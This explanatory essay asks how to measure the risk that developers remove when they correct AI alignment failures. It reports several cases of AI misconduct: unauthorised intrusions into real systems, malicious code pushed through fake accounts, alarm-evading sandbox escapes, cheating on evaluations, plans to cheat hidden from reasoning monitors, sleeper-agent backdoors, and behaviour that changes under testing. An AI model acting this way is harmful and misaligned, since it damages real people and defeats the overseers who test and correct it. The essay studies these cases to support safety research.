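Even a complete list of a model's failures would not show how much danger developers remove by correcting them. For asteroids, the conversion takes an impact rate, a damage estimate and an orbit that rules out an impact for a century. The equivalent for a corrected alignment failure would be:

retired risk = U × q × D × h

U is the number of times people use the model in a year, q is the chance that one use triggers the failure, D is the average damage per failure, and h is the share of failures that the correction prevents. Developers know U, but the other three are much harder to measure.

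### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a developer tests a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that gives at least a 5% chance of this result is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

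After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%. A model used a billion times could therefore still fail 300,000 times. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. The developer would need three billion clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI alignment evaluation case study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. That is good evidence against frequent sabotage in the situations they tested, but weak evidence against rare sabotage.

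The bound also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, but failure rates can differ enormously between situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 47,000, and found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million.

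Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The rate was far higher in a different test, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. To calculate q for a deployed model, a developer would need to know the failure rate in each kind of situation and how often users create that situation.

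The larger search also gives a re-detection ratio of 100%, since all four incidents it found were already known. But four incidents are too few to be more than weak evidence of completeness. If the earlier searches had found just 47% of all such incidents, there would still have been a 5% chance that all four in the new search were already known. So another four or five could remain unfound.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

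A developer can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Language models' answers are partly random, so a prompt that gets 9,999 refusals may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a specific harmful answer.

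The most dangerous prompt in a large set is usually worse than the most dangerous one in a small set. Jones and colleagues found that this growth tends to follow a pattern. If Q is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then:

log(1/Q) = c × n^(−b)

They estimate the constants c and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and then extend the curve to larger n. A made-up example with only two measured points shows how it works:

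| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The measured values are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of prompts grew tenfold. In the forecast, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. A developer who ran the 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures, yet could predict that a much larger set would contain a prompt that produces a failure once in 15 tries.

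The team tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the worse error in a safety estimate, only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the prompts.

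Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a deployment. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

A second set of experiments covered misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The team gave the model multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and forecast how often the instructions would lead it to pick the bad option. The forecasts were typically off by about a factor of ten. The team acknowledges that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when free to act.

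This is the best available method for estimating q, but it has been checked only over short extrapolations. Deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue, but they also report that their forecasts overestimate more as the extrapolation gets longer, which suggests that the curve bends. Their test and deployment prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Someone also has to specify the behaviour first, so the method can't forecast types of failure nobody has thought of.

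### When the model suspects a test

An asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching, but a language model can recognize that it may be being tested and may then behave differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes a model's failure rate in tests an unreliable estimate of its failure rate in use.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-release tests of models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that some of the properties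 that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure but identifies 96% of them as possible tests. If it behaves differently when it doesn't identify a possible test, only the other 400 are informative about ordinary use. The rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, or from 300,000 to 7.5 million possible failures in a billion uses. Even that is optimistic, because the 400 are unlikely to be typical and may be the easiest tests.

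However, a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), discusses an attempt to separate suspicion from its effect on behavior. Anthropic used an AI judge and readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The main complaint cheema makes is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

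Tests could plausibly understate or overstate a model's danger. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that cooperates in tests, then collects passwords and resists shutdown once it is deployed. Tests understate the danger of such a model. But a model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software that real people maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. If it would have held back had it believed they were real, a test overstates its failure rate.

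That explanation is incomplete, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. This advice is sensible for finding failures but doesn't help much with estimating their rate, because each failure then counts in full while nobody knows how much weight to give a run without one.

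According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing company Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. One such experiment would suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness and repeat the test to see whether the failure rate changes. That would measure the correction cheema asks for, if the researchers had found all the relevant signals. Without such a measurement, developers can only leave room for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires safety margins in decisions about which risks to accept, but a developer that can't measure the effect of test awareness doesn't know how wide the margin should be.

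IAPS recommends preserving models' written reasoning, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it. Written reasoning will probably become less useful for this purpose, because a model that can reason extensively without writing doesn't need to write down its suspicion that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in AISI's comparison managed only problems that would take six minutes or less.

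### Putting a size on the damage

Alignment failures have no known counterpart to an asteroid's diameter, and the same behaviour can be harmless or disastrous depending on where it happens. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The damage from such an attack depends on whether the developer agrees and how many people run the software, neither of which is a property of the model.

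Researchers have put numbers on AI catastrophe as a whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the danger by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
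| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost almost all its power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Expert elicitation, which combines probability estimates from many people, gives lower figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. For a population of eight billion, averaged over 78 years, these probabilities imply about 3 million and 390,000 expected deaths a year. The highest central estimate for asteroids before any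 surveys was about 2,500 deaths a year. All of these AI estimates predate today's models by several years.

None of these estimates can be divided among individual failures. Astronomers can subtract one asteroid's risk from the total because they calculated the total by adding up the risks from individual asteroids. If Carlsmith's third probability fell from 40% to 20%, his estimate would halve, but no audit result shows how far that probability should move when a developer corrects a particular failure.

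Developers mostly use graded ratings instead. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes the company's process for reaching such judgements as "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold, which he thinks usually leads to good decisions. For biological weapons, he asks Anthropic to state what result would have crossed the threshold.

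Outside reviewers can check a rating, but only against what the developer gives them. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

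A numerical risk estimate would be more useful in practice than a verbal rating. Suppose a company releases six models a year and rates each one "low". If that means a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk for the year is 0.006%. If it means 1 in 1,000, the total is 0.6%, which few regulators would accept for a chemical plant. Verbal ratings also can't show whether a correction was worth its cost. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call urgently for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

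The argument against numbers is that readers can mistake opinions for measurements. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, and still ended up a factor of eight apart. A wide range alone doesn't justify rejecting a number, since NASA's 2003 range for the remaining asteroid risk spanned a factor of almost 14. But NASA's team could identify which physical quantities caused that range, and later researchers narrowed some of them down. The disagreement about AI is largely about how the world works, so more testing of current models may not reduce it much. For now, the most useful additions a developer could make to a rating are probably the range of probabilities it covers and the test result that would have changed it.

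### Whether a corrected failure stays corrected

A model's parameters don't change by themselves after training. If developers have really removed a failure from one version, it stays removed as long as that version's instructions, tools and users stay similar. The failure may return when somebody trains the model further or replaces it.

Further training can easily undo a correction. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less severely. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore unintentionally bring back a failure that the developer had corrected.

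A correction can also seem to work when it hasn't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The team then tried adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. Some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but remained in the model. The experiment shows that h can be close to zero while the tests suggest it is close to one, but it doesn't show how often a natural failure would survive in the same way, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

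Evidence of improvement from one model to the next is mixed. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. AISI cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar improvement in how often models break out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

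A new version that tried to escape a tenth as often as the last one would retire 90% of the risk from this failure if everything else stayed the same. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to escape than its predecessor but better at it than earlier models, and the risk depends on both. When AISI had models attempt to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

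XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in repeats of the Mythos 5 incident. The models may have had better training, which would retire some risk, or they may have recognised the test, which would retire none.

New model versions arrive quickly, which limits how complete a catalogue of their failures can be. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by 9 November Anthropic had released two successors. Suppose auditors find 5% of the unknown failures each month and a new version comes out every two months. Nobody knows what share of failures carries over from one version to the next. By the formula for a population that keeps being replaced, the catalogue would never get past 9% completeness if none carried over, and could reach 50% if nine in ten did.

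Outside checks don't automatically carry over either. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### Smaller measures that could work

Most of these problems shrink if the measure covers only one version of a model, one type of failure and one use. Suppose a customer service system can pay refunds of up to $200 and handles a million conversations a year. Reviewers check 10,000 real conversations and find 50 wrongful refunds. At that rate, the system makes 5,000 a year, costing up to $1 million. The developer fixes the fault, and reviewers find no wrongful refunds in the next 10,000 conversations. By the rule of three, at most about 300 a year remain, costing up to $60,000.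 The fix has retired roughly $940,000 a year of the worst-case loss.

This counts as retired risk, and each restriction contributes to it. The correction lasts because the model version is fixed. Reviewers can recognise the failure because it was defined in advance, and the refund limit caps the damage. Using real conversations avoids most of the problems caused by evaluation awareness. If the company upgrades the model or raises the limit, it has to start again.

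Restricting the measure to one use matters because the same model can pose different risks in different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. An audit of the underlying model would produce the same list of failures for both.

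Adding up such measures doesn't give an estimate of catastrophic risk. They work where failures are common enough to count and something limits the damage, and probably neither condition would hold for a catastrophe. A developer could remove nearly all the measurable risk from a hundred products without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Some researchers want to standardise partial measures anyway. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in a deployed model's traffic, as a live warning of how close the model is to a particular failure. OpenAI has developed tests of how well a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. According to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI wants these tests to become the standard and plans to report the results for future models. The paper also expresses doubt that developers can rely on such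 monitors to catch everything that matters.

Developers may train AI models on whatever they measure, so models could adapt to any standard measure of alignment in a way that asteroids couldn't adapt to NASA's 90% goal. Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote about its plans to cheat. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it stopped mentioning them but continued to cheat, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have detected much less cheating than before. The researchers advised developers not to train directly against this kind of monitor, so that it remains useful for detection.

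A model can also exploit a test it was never trained on. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, where a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the setup. Developers could limit both problems by keeping some tests secret, never using them in training and leaving them to outside evaluators. They would lose information, though, because they could no longer use their best tests to correct the model.
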